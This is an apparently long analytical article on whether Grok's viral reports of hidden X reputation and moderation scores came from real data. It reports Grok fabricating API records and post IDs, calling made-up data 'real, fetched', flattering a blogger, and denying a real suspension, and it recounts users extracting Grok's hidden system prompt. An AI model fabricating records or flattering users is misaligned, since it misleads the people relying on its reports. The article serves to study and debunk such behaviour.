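Twitter has used hidden reputation scores. Long before Musk bought the company, Search Engine Land's *TweepRank?* reported that co-founder Ev Williams had said on stage that Twitter kept a score for every user and used it to help decide whom to recommend. In its guide to the code first released in 2023, X describes Tweepcred as a way of "calculating X User reputation" and also lists visibility filters and models that detect abusive content. Musk confirmed that Tweepcred existed when he promised in 2023 to delete it, but the Media Research Center believed in 2025 that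 it was still in use.

Grok's other terms also have partial counterparts. *The Algorithm's Aristocracy*, a commentary on the code, cites a file called UserMass and a penalty for accounts that follow many more people than follow them. Mass Appeal, Reputation, Toxicity and Follower in Grok's answers resemble mass, reputation, abuse detection and follower ratios in X's code, which gave readers who compared them some reason to think that Grok had information about how X works.

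Grok may well have known these names from public sources. Twitter released the code months before Grok existed, and outsiders wrote about it at length. *Awesome Twitter Algo*, by Brigadir and Boykis, explains what parts of the release do, and a language model trained on pages like that could learn all the names. But as tweethunter tells its customers, X calculates each account's actual Tweepcred on its servers and doesn't make it public. The matching names therefore support the claim that X had a reputation score, but provide very little evidence about whether Grok could see Vance's.

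The match is also loose. *The Algorithm's Aristocracy* describes mass and the follower ratio as inputs to Tweepcred. Grok listed them as separate measures alongside Reputation, so its formula would count the same information more than once. Grok also defined them differently, as the diversity of an account's followers and its ability to keep them. Someone who had seen the names but not the calculations could make these mistakes.

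### Later users who cited Grok

In January 2025, users shared scores of 38 out of 100 that Grok had given them. According to The Week, Grok gave that number to everyone who asked for an X score or a reputation score, which no useful rating system would do. When users asked for a "social credit score", Grok replied that no official one existed and mentioned posts in which people had jokingly estimated an "X Score" for some users. Grok may have picked up the number from those posts, in which case each user who shared a 38 would have made the next one more likely. Musk said at the time that the algorithm had not changed.

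In January 2026, the month of the Grok reports, a blogger published *You are Still Being Censored by X* (2026), most of which is a reply from Grok with evidence dated to October 2025. The blogger presented the reply as verification that Musk had never removed the old Twitter's censorship. Grok told the blogger "you're right on the core truth" and treated their lack of traffic growth since 2022 as proof. But it cited no label on the blogger's account, no restricted post and no score. It relied on the public code and on posts by an X user, @The1Parzival, whom it credited with describing a mass score, a reputation score and a toxicity score.

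The Media Research Center had named the same person's analysis as a source for its 2025 study, which used a script to ask Grok to rate outlets on nearly the same measures. Grok's answers and the complaints about X therefore drew on some of the same public posts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. By January 2026, when VICE found a field called hidden_reputation_score in Grok's output, people on X had been discussing such a score for years.

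Grok also told the blogger that it had fetched X's code and checked it ("pulled the repo myself"). It may have done so, but Mei and colleagues found that Grok had promised users on X that it would follow them back, which it could not do.

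## What Grok can look up on X

Grok's own descriptions of what it can see are unreliable, so the tools that xAI's engineers gave it are better evidence. A tool here is a function, such as a search engine, that the language model can trigger and other software runs.

### How a tool call works

Suppose someone asks Grok what an account has posted lately about trains. The model has instructions describing each tool and the format for using it. Instead of answering straight away, it writes a request, which with an invented account name might contain:

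```
tool: x_keyword_search
query: from:example_user trains
mode: Latest
limit: 10
```

xAI's software recognises the request and runs the search. It then adds the matching posts to the conversation as text. The model continues from this longer text, either with another request or with an answer for the user. It chooses what to ask for, but has no control over what the software sends back.

Willison's *Grok* (2025), a programmer's blog post, describes asking Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Before answering, Grok searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Hamas OR Gaza)".

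A hidden score could therefore get into a Grok report if a tool returned it or if xAI's software had placed it in the prompt. Otherwise it would have to come from the model's training, and would probably be out of date. X says on its Grok help page that the platform data it shares for training consists of public posts with their engagement figures, public profiles, public Spaces (live audio rooms) and people's conversations with Grok. Outsiders can't check this, because xAI discloses very little about training. In its *xAI Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, which grades AI developers on openness, gave the company one point across the first 26 indicators, which cover training data and computing. xAI earned that point for disclosing who provides its computing power.

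Grok is also unlikely to get an account's moderation record from its prompt. The copies of Grok's prompts in elifuzz's *grok* (2026) contain blanks that software fills with details such as the current date or the user's full name. One template for replies on X has a blank for a ready-made analysis of a post, but none has a blank for an account's moderation record. The system prompt also comes before the user's first message, so it would not normally hold data on an account the user hasn't named yet. Software could spot the name in the message and insert a record, but that would amount to a lookup tool.

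X may also share some data about the person asking, including their interests and top posts, to personalise Grok's answers. This might help Grok describe that person's own account, but it wouldn't explain reports on other people's accounts, such as Danny DeVito's.

### The tools in Grok's prompts

The elifuzz collection has prompts from shortly before and shortly after the Grok reports: one for a test version of Grok 4.1, dated 24 December 2025, and one for Grok 4.2, dated 17 February 2026. These are the tools for X in both, with a Grok 4 prompt from July 2025 for comparison:

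| Tool | What it fetches | July 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Posts matching words, authors, dates or numbers of likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Semantic search | Posts close in meaning to a query | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User search | Accounts matching a name or query | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thread fetch | A post with the posts around it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
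| Video viewer | Frames and subtitles from a video on X | Yes | Yes | No |

No description mentions labels, limits on reach or a score for an account. The only score in the definitions is for semantic search, and it measures how well a post matches the query.

Grok also had general tools for searching the web, opening web pages, viewing images and running Python code. According to the December and February prompts, the code runs without internet access, apart from a connection to a financial data service, so it couldn't send its own requests to X's servers. The browsing tool can request any web address, but it could have retrieved the scores only if X had put them on a page that Grok could open. Grok 4.2 leads a team of other models, but its prompt gives them the same tools, so they don't give it access to anything more.

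xAI's documentation for outside developers agrees with these copies. xAI's *X Search*, last updated in October 2026, lists the same four functions for finding posts, users and threads. xAI charges developers for each post or profile fetched, and the page mentions no third kind of record.

The lists specify what the model can request, but not all the data it gets back. User search returns profiles, and neither the prompts nor the documentation lists the fields in a profile. The published definitions would be the same whether or not X's software attached a hidden score to each profile it sent to Grok.

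Unlike the December copy, the February prompt also instructs Grok to be truthful about its capabilities and to acknowledge uncertainty about them. If xAI had added this instruction by late January, it could help explain why Grok began denying that the reports contained internal data. The December copy's rule on jailbreaks was also narrower than February's, covering only attempts to break a few core policies, mostly about crime.

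### What a profile contains

The best public description of X's account records is the documentation for its API, the service through which outside programs request data from X. X's *Get Users Me* covers requests for the logged-in user's account, and listed 24 optional fields in August 2026. Most appear on profile pages, such as the name, location, creation date and number of followers. Some, like the confirmed email address, are private.

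Only one of the 24 fields, "withheld", concerns moderation. It lists countries where X blocks the account. Posts have a similar field and another, "possibly_sensitive", that marks links to material such as adult content. The documentation lists no reputation score or measure of how much X is restricting an account, even for the account's owner. Among the entries VICE described in the Grok reports, only whether the account pays for Premium has a close counterpart.

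This evidence is indirect because Grok may not use the public API. X and xAI could connect their systems privately, and that connection could carry more fields. But the API withholds moderation scores even from the account's owner, so X would have been far less careful with them if it had given them to a chatbot that anyone can question.

Grok could still infer a good deal about an account's reach from public numbers. A clause of xAI's privacy policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, lists followers, views, likes, reposts, shares and replies among the data its service uses. If an account has 200,000 followers but its posts get about 400 views each, a model given those numbers might well put "Extreme" in a field for reach suppression. That might be right, but the followers could also be fake or have stopped using X years ago.

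Grok could also infer from search results that an account is suppressed. If its search tool applies the same visibility filters as X's ordinary search, it would return few or no posts from an account hidden from search, and Grok could correctly write "Suppressed" beside search_visibility without seeing any moderation record. xAI doesn't document whether the tool applies those filters. This possibility makes a correct value in that field weaker evidence of a leak.

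### How complete the published prompts are

In May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. Six months later, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reported that xAI regularly released the full text. It found no similar practice at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

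As of September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the collection was last updated on 18 November 2025. That was one day after the public release of Grok 4.1, which VentureBeat's *Grok 4.1 Fast's compelling dev access and Agent Tools API* (2025) dates to 17 November. xAI's own collection was therefore two months old when the Grok reports circulated, and the December and February prompts are known only from a third party. Those prompts agree with xAI's developer documentation, so it is unlikely that someone invented the tools in them, but the copies could still be incomplete.

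xAI had also missed things while it was still publishing. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, described an example from July 2025. After Grok posted antisemitic material, xAI partly blamed an instruction telling it not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Willison noted that this text did not appear anywhere in the published history. xAI had therefore run Grok on at least one instruction that it had not made public. A published prompt can also omit the tools. The Future of Life Institute mentions this problem with Anthropic's prompts, which were otherwise among the most open.

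Willison's post was mainly about Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month. An anonymous user had asked it for its system prompt and got the reply "Unable to show system prompt". When the user asked whether the prompt contained an instruction not to reveal it, the reply was yes. An xAI employee had earlier written that the company left its prompts unprotected so that users could see them, but the employee's post had since disappeared.

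Willison added that the refusal might have been a display fault, because Grok's prompt used formatting tags that the app failed to show properly. Another user got around the fault and obtained part of a prompt, though Grok may have found that text by searching for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. The text listed abilities for Grok, followed by the words "and many others as well". That phrase may only have referred to things like writing poems, but it shows that a list of abilities in a prompt need not be complete.

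### Micah Lee's conversation with Grok

In February 2025, eleven months before the Grok reports, software engineer Micah Lee tried to get internal data out of Grok 3 and published the whole conversation in *Grok will share detailed responses from X's API*. According to its replies, Grok could read public posts, profiles, Spaces, lists, polls, attached media and trends, but it couldn't read direct messages, see which posts a particular person had liked, or post or like anything itself. It also printed account and post records in JSON that looked like output from X's API. Lee concluded that Grok would share every detail the API gave it.

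Nearly all of this relies on Grok's own statements, and much of their content came from Lee's questions. He suggested that Grok used the X API and named several kinds of data it might be able to read, and Grok agreed and elaborated. Grok said it couldn't see likes after he told it they were private. He didn't ask about moderation data, and Grok neither claimed nor denied having access to it.

The general outline was probably right. phrawzty's *Grok (x.ai) prompt* (2025), a copy of Grok 3's instructions from two months later, tells the model it can analyse X profiles and posts and search X for current information. The records themselves are much less reliable. Grok said that it had "approximated some counts" in Elon Musk's account record, including his follower count. It also gave the creation date as 2 June 2007, but Musk's profile shows he joined in June 2009.

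A post number provides a better check. Grok quoted a post that Musk had supposedly made that evening, 25 February 2025, and gave its ID as 1830381351871635877. X builds the time of posting into its IDs. Dividing an ID by 2²², which is 4,194,304, gives the number of milliseconds since a fixed moment on 4 November 2010:

1830381351871635877 ÷ 4,194,304 ≈ 436,397,000,000 milliseconds ≈ 5,051 days

The post's ID corresponds to 1 September 2024, almost six months too early. A post from the evening of the conversation would have an ID beginning with 1894. Grok may still have quoted a real post, finding the text through a search and making up the ID. Its reply would then have mixed data it had looked up with data it had made up, with nothing in the JSON to show which was which.

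Lee next asked Grok to request Musk's likes from the server and describe the response. Grok replied that it couldn't make the request and would model the result. It printed a realistic "403 Forbidden" error with technical headers. One header showed when a usage limit would reset, written as a count of seconds that works out to February 2022, three years in the past.

Lee asked Grok whether it had really contacted the server. Grok confirmed that it had not, and offered a different record to prove that it could fetch real data. The record showed Musk's post again, now with 12,456 likes, and Grok called it "real, fetched via my X integration". It still had the ID from September 2024. Grok had admitted that the error was simulated, but at least one value in the record it called real was wrong.

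### Why the number of users matters

Grok answers so many questions that even rare inventions would produce plenty of screenshots. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts addressed to @grok in the last seven days of August 2025. Grok replied to about 62% of such posts over their study period, and in about 3% of the exchanges they classified, it acted as what they call a "Platform Insider", supplying information about X and its users. Together these figures suggest:

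7,100,000 × 0.62 × 0.03 ≈ 130,000 replies

This is a rough estimate for one unusually busy week. The 3% comes from English-language posts, and the estimate leaves out private chats with Grok. If even one in 1,000 of the replies it counts contained a convincing invented record, users would have seen about 130 of them.

The same numbers are weak evidence against a real leak. So many people asked about accounts that, if Grok had been returning moderation records, someone should have received a detail they could later confirm. Neither VICE nor Mei and colleagues describe such a case. But until August 2026 users had few ways to check an internal label, so a correct answer could easily have gone unnoticed. Mei and colleagues sorted the exchanges by type and did not compare Grok's answers with X's records.

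### What an undocumented tool would require

Most likely, Grok in January 2026 could search posts, find profiles, read threads and see public engagement figures, but could not read moderation records. The lists from before and after the reports support this, as does xAI's documentation. A Grok report could have used real posts and follower counts while the model made up the rest, much as it may have done with Musk's post.

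User search might have returned hidden fields along with each profile, or xAI might have had a tool that it left out of the lists. Both possibilities are hard to rule out. An unlisted tool isn't absurd, because X's staff would have good uses for a chatbot that could read the labels attached by Grox, the part of X's code that classifies posts, and a company can expose an internal tool to the public by mistake. But such a leak would need a working connection to the moderation records, the accidental release, and prompts that never mentioned the tool, and there is no direct evidence of any of these. The invented-name test also makes a lookup less likely.

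Developers can now see some of what Grok looks up when it searches X through xAI's API, because the response lists every function the model called and counts the posts and profiles it fetched. A tester could ask for a moderation report this way and see whether Grok looked anything up before writing it. If Grok returned a full report with a score but made no function calls, the score would have come from the model alone. The chatbot in X might have other tools, so the test would not settle what happened in January 2026.

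## Experiments on models asked about themselves and about invented things

VICE's invented score was a single trial on one chatbot. Researchers have put thousands of similar questions to other language models, and the results help show which features of the Grok reports a chatbot would produce even without access to X's records. None of these experiments used the Grok report prompt, so they apply to the reports only by analogy.

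### Descriptions of things that don't exist

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, asked 13 models about made-up things. They created 8,000 names, such as "Penapis lusitanica", by mixing words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked them against databases of real names. For another 1,950, they had language models invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and used web searches to confirm that none existed.

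The right response is to say that one doesn't know the thing. The false acceptance rate is the share of questions where the model treats it as real instead. Another language model did the marking, and its verdicts matched those of human judges about 95% of the time. These are the rates for six of the models, where "B" stands for billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts:

| Model | Mixed names of species and medicines | Invented businesses, events and products |
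|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 95% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 67% | 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 66% | 19% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 60% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 41% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 11% | 2% |

All 13 models accepted the mixed names more often than the invented businesses and products, probably because Latin species names follow a strict pattern and so many real species are obscure that an unfamiliar name doesn't look suspicious. The score name that VICE invented is more like the species names than the bookshop, since it joins real technical words in a familiar format, so it isn't very surprising that Grok accepted it. But the models in the table date from 2024, and their results vary too widely to estimate a figure for Grok.

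Larger models did better in some families, but size doesn't fully explain the results. Llama 3.3 70B is newer than Llama 3.1 70B and just as large, yet it accepted far more of the mixed names. A model can also have a low false acceptance rate because it declines to answer most questions. The smallest Llama model accepted only 20% of the mixed names, but when Bang and colleagues asked it questions that Wikipedia could answer, it declined 83% of them. GPT-4o declined 4% of the Wikipedia questions and got 53% right.

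Some models added caveats to made-up answers. One of the Claude models described a nonexistent plant as a flowering species native to Mexico, with the caveat that this was about all it could "confidently provide". Even this short description was false, but many readers would take the caveat as a sign of care.

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has real material that doesn't contain the right one. Bang and colleagues review an earlier test, FaithEval, in which some questions come with a passage that doesn't answer them. Models often gave a confident wrong answer instead of saying that the passage lacked one, and the resulting gap in performance ranged from 13.6% to 68.4% across chat models. This is the closest experimental match for a chatbot that fetches an account's real profile, finds no moderation score in it, and makes one up.

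### How often Grok guesses

The best regular source of figures on guessing is a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, with short answers such as a name, date or number. The models had to answer from memory, without search tools, and were told that not answering was better than being wrong. Another model marked each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

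The test's "hallucination rate" has a narrow definition:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Grok 4 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 64%. Out of every 100 questions, it failed to answer 61 correctly and gave a wrong answer to about 39 of those (0.64 × 61). It was wrong about as often as it was right, so the 64% rate does not mean that 64% of its answers were false.

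Bang and colleagues define the same term differently, as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers attempted. By that definition, Grok 4's rate would be at most about 50%.

Grok's rate has varied a great deal from version to version:

| Model | Figure published | Correct answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% |
| Grok 4.20 (a reasoning version) | April 2026 | not given | 17% |
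| Grok 4.3 | July 2026 | 35% | 25% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 52% | 54% |

The 17% was the lowest rate of any model Artificial Analysis listed that April. Three months later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 knew much more than Grok 4.3 but also guessed more, and called this a common pattern in larger models. By the same calculation as before, wrong answers rose from about 16 to about 26 per 100 questions, so the increase isn't just an effect of the smaller denominator.

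The test has since changed. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier version's because the firm removed questions that had become too easy. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed two of Google's Gemini 4 models with the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B was next at 8%. Its name suggests a tiny model by current standards, so a low rate evidently doesn't require much knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 had the most correct answers, 79%. No Grok model was among the three with the lowest rates. The 54% for Grok 4.5 is also out of date, since SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) announced a newer model in September in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026).

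Grok 4.1, the latest public release when the Grok reports circulated, came between the model that scored 64% and the one that scored 17%. Neither score is the probability that a Grok report was invented. The questions in AA-Omniscience have published answers, and models are encouraged to abstain. Users of the report prompt asked Grok for data that X doesn't publish, in a format with many fields to complete. Both differences would tend to make Grok invent more than it would in the test.

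### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Their explanation for such errors has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false, and prove that errors in the two are linked:

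rate of errors in writing ≳ 2 × rate of errors in sorting

The sorting test uses equal numbers of true statements and random false ones. A model can learn to sort correct spellings from mistakes because spelling has patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that hasn't seen a particular person's birthday can do little better than guess. Its sorting error approaches 1/2, and the formula then implies that almost every such birthday it writes will be wrong. The full result includes small corrections and applies to models that reproduce the statistics of their training text fairly well. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would imitate ordinary writing poorly.

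Rare facts also lead to errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. A moderation score that X has never made public would not appear at all, so Grok could not have learned it from public text.

The second stage of training is supposed to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails because developers optimise models for tests that reward guessing. Suppose a model has to state an account's score from 1 to 100 and has no information, so that its guess has a 1% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, the average results are:

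guess: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01

"I don't know": 0

Guessing is never worse under these rules, and it is better whenever there is any chance of being right. AA-Omniscience deducts a point for a wrong answer, which makes the same guess worth 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98. More generally, if the chance of being right is p and a wrong answer costs k points, a guess is worth p − k(1 − p). This is above zero only when p is greater than k ÷ (k + 1):

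| Cost of a wrong answer | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), most of the best-known tests, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench is an exception. It grades answers to real users' requests on a 10-point scale, but its guidelines still suggest a lower mark for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

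The calculation shows that developers have an incentive to produce models that guess, but not how much of the guessing this incentive causes. Grok's rate more than doubled from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, which could reflect a change in what xAI rewarded, but Grok 4.5 was also three times as large.

Social media add a similar incentive outside training, because users had much more reason to share a Grok report containing a score than a reply in which Grok said it had no such data. Even if Grok had usually declined to give a score, the reports in circulation would have looked much the same.

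### What models can report about themselves

Several groups have studied whether a language model's statements about itself deserve special trust. Their results bear on both the Grok reports and Grok's later denial.

The usual test is whether the model has privileged access, which means it can report something about its own workings that an outsider couldn't infer equally well from the same text. The term comes from philosophy, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains it with hunger. You know you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your expression or what you say.

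In an influential 2024 experiment, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes this as a sign that the first model used information about itself that was not visible in its behaviour.

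Song and colleagues got a less favourable result in 2025 when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities each model assigned to the sentences. If models could access their own workings, each model's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that similarity between models largely explained the advantage a model had in judging itself.

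Another dispute concerned temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a less likely word. Higher settings make the text more erratic. Comsa and Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), proposed that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. They found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly identify its own temperature setting.

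Song and colleagues suspected that the model was judging its temperature setting from how odd the sentence looked. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), they tested four models on sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures. In the first condition, a model wrote a sentence and judged its own temperature. In the second, the same model received only the prompt and the finished sentence, and in the third, a different model received them. If models had privileged access to their own temperature, the first condition should have given the best results. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the models' answers followed the style of the text, whatever the actual temperature, so anyone who read the sentence could have made the same judgment.

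Later experiments avoid this problem by changing the model's internal activity directly. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2025, uses a method called concept injection. Researchers add the activity pattern associated with a concept while the model is running, then check whether the model reports it. Lindsey concluded that models can accurately report their internal states, but do so inconsistently. They can also misdescribe how they do arithmetic. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also altered internal activity while keeping the visible text the same, and found that the changes affected the model's reports. This is much better evidence than the temperature test because the models couldn't have worked out their answers from the text alone.

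Lindsey also points out that an accurate self-description need not involve introspection. A model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to say so. Grok's statements about its access to X could likewise come from its training or its system prompt, and would then be only as accurate and up to date as those sources.

The research leaves room for some real self-knowledge in language models. But introspection concerns only what happens inside a model as it runs, and an account's moderation score, if it exists, is in X's database. Grok would have to look up the score, as a person has to look up their bank balance, however good its introspection was.

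Introspection could help with the narrower question of whether a number in a report came from retrieved text or was made up on the spot, but models are unreliable even on this. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the right answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. A model can therefore give an incomplete account of where its answer came from, even when the source is in the prompt.

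### Grok's explanations of its own suspension

X's brief suspension of Grok's account on 11 August 2025 gave users a natural experiment, because they could ask Grok why X had suspended it. The answer was in X's records and known to its staff, although the question sounds like one about Grok's inner workings.

Grok also gave conflicting answers about whether it had been suspended at all. Rizwan (2025), in *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?*, reported that Grok dismissed a screenshot of the suspension as "a fake". In other posts, it acknowledged the suspension and explained it. One of these, which NDTV reproduced, said that X had flagged Grok's content, including its citations of United Nations and International Court of Justice reports on Gaza, under the rules on hateful conduct. Those reports contain no information on why X suspended the account, although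 citing them made the post look well supported.

One of Grok's explanations may have been partly right. Musk's remark that the suspension was an error doesn't rule out an automatic flag on one of Grok's posts. Grok may also have repeated guesses it found in users' posts. In either case, readers couldn't have told from the replies which explanation was correct.

### How stable a model's scores are

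Asking Grok for the same score several times is a useful test only if one knows how much scores vary when a language model invents or estimates them.

A model's invented numbers can be consistent. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that GPT-4o, asked for a random number between 1 and 10, may say 7 more than 60% of the time. If two people each asked it once, both would get 7 at least 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), while two truly random picks would match only 10% of the time. Users who compared answers might conclude that the number came from real data. The identical scores of 38 that Grok gave people in January 2025 could have a similar cause.

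More evidence comes from research on language models as judges, where developers ask one model to grade the answers of another. The results depend on the settings and the task:

- *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 models five times with each of three prompts, at temperature 0, which makes the output as predictable as possible. Agreement between runs was at least 95.54%, and changing the type of prompt made very little difference.
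- *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used a temperature of 1. A model agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time and with other models' verdicts 76% of the time. The wording of the prompt and the order of the answers also affected the results.
- *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each answer on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. At least one rating in five differed from the most common one. The scores also crowded together near the top of the scale, which produced many ties.

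*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed best with human graders on a scale of 0 to 5. This result gives no reason to think that the extra precision of a score out of 100 is real. Many of the ratings that Grok gave the Media Research Center were multiples of five, which suggests that it was using a much coarser scale than the numbers implied.

These studies can help in planning a repeat test of Grok. Suppose Grok makes up an account's score but gives the same number 80% of the time. Three separate requests would all return that number about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a tester could easily mistake it for a stored value. Ten requests would all return it only 11% of the time. But if Grok gave the same number 98% of the time, all ten requests would return it about 82% of the time.

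Rewording the request is another useful test. If the score comes from a stored field, a database should return the same number whether the user calls it a "hostility index" or a "kindness index", or else report that no such field exists. A score the model estimates could easily change with the name. Most of the studies above used shorter scales than Grok's or asked for verdicts, so they don't show how large that change would be.

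Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) has two small models grade each answer three times from 0 to 100. It measures how consistent each model's scores are separately from how well they match people's scores, because a model can repeat the same bad score every time. Similarly, ten matching Grok reports could all be wrong about how X treats an account.

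### When a chatbot discloses real instructions

Chatbots have sometimes revealed real hidden information, so the fact that Grok often invents things isn't enough to dismiss the reports. In February 2025, Grok was blocking results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and users got it to display the real instruction to do so. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI.

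The case is real counter-evidence, but a chatbot can disclose a system prompt much more easily than a moderation record, because the prompt is already in the text the model works from.

The strongest check on a disclosed prompt is for the operator to confirm it in a statement or publish the same text. Without that, researchers can compare copies that different people obtained in separate conversations with different questions. Long passages that match word for word are hard to explain as invention. If a model were making up a 500-word prompt and had a 99% chance of repeating each word from the previous version, it would reproduce the whole text less than 1% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). This check doesn't work for a score from 1 to 100, because two invented scores can easily match.

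Matching copies can still mislead if the text was already public, since the model could have learned it in training or found it in a search. Researchers therefore look for details that weren't public when the chatbot disclosed them and were later confirmed, such as the name of a tool that later appears in official documentation. They can also check whether the chatbot's behaviour fits what it disclosed. If it disclosed an instruction to ignore certain sources, it should avoid those sources in ordinary conversations but still use comparable ones. This is most convincing when nobody would have predicted the behaviour without the instruction.

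The Grok reports do badly on these checks. X hasn't confirmed the data, VICE didn't quote any details of a restriction that an account's owner could have confirmed later, and any recurring field names may have come from the users' prompt.

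## What X's published code shows about scoring

X's published code shows that the company has scored both accounts and posts. It also shows what some of those scores measure and how X uses them, so readers can compare them with the Grok reports. It can't show whether Grok could read the scores in January 2026.

### Tweepcred

Twitter had hidden reputation scores by 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter calculates reputation scores for its users* (2010). Search Engine Land reported that co-founder Ev Williams, who disclosed the scores, said he would have liked to make them public but agreed with his interviewer that people would then game them. It isn't clear whether Tweepcred, which appeared in the code Twitter released on 31 March 2023, descended from those scores.

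Tweepcred adapts PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. PageRank treats a page as important if important pages link to it. With accounts in place of pages, an account has a high score if accounts with high scores follow it. This definition is circular, because each follower's score depends on that follower's own followers. Software gets around the problem by giving every account the same score to begin with, then recalculating all of them until they stop changing. The standard formula is:

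score = (1 − d) ÷ N + d × sum over followers of (follower's score ÷ number of accounts that follower follows)

N is the number of accounts, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The first part gives every account a small minimum score. The second part divides each account's score equally among the accounts it follows.

Take a network of three accounts. Ana follows Ben and Cleo, Ben follows Cleo, and Cleo follows Ana. Each starts with 1/3. In the first round, Cleo gets half of Ana's score and all of Ben's:

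0.05 + 0.85 × (0.333 ÷ 2 + 0.333) = 0.475

| Round | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| Settled | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

Ana and Ben have one follower each, but Ana ends up with a much higher score. Her follower is Cleo, who has the highest score and follows nobody else. Ben's follower is Ana, who splits her score between two accounts.

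This calculation doesn't use what the accounts post. If Ben started insulting people, his score would change only if somebody followed or unfollowed someone as a result. Twitter's version was more complicated and gave some connections more weight than others. According to *Twitter Algorithm Review*, by pashanomics, it also divided an account's score by up to 50 if the account followed more than 2,500 others but had few followers. Action against an account might have affected its Tweepcred indirectly through these extra inputs. But an abusive account with a large and well-connected following could still score well, and a polite newcomer would score badly.

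Tweepcred runs from 0 to 100, almost the same scale as the moderation score in the January claim. But a respected news agency would be near the top for Tweepcred and presumably near the bottom for offensiveness. Anyone who mistook Tweepcred for a measure of offensiveness would conclude that X's best-connected accounts were the most offensive.

Tweepcred seems to have survived at least until 2025, despite Musk's promise to delete it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* examined an updated version of the 2023 code and cites the formula that scales Tweepcred reputation to 0–100 as something outsiders can inspect completely. The auditors excluded old code that nothing in the published feed still used, so the formula was probably still connected to the feed.

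### What X released, and when

Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the 2023 release "highly redacted" but saw no sign that the published parts were fake. The code contained flags for whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican, and whether Musk had written a post. These flags were widely reported to be for testing and monitoring, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *X's Reply-spam it's limited, you deserve to know why* (2026), a set of notes by the blogger Clayton Bax. They show that Twitter's software sorted some accounts by politics, but they are not scores.

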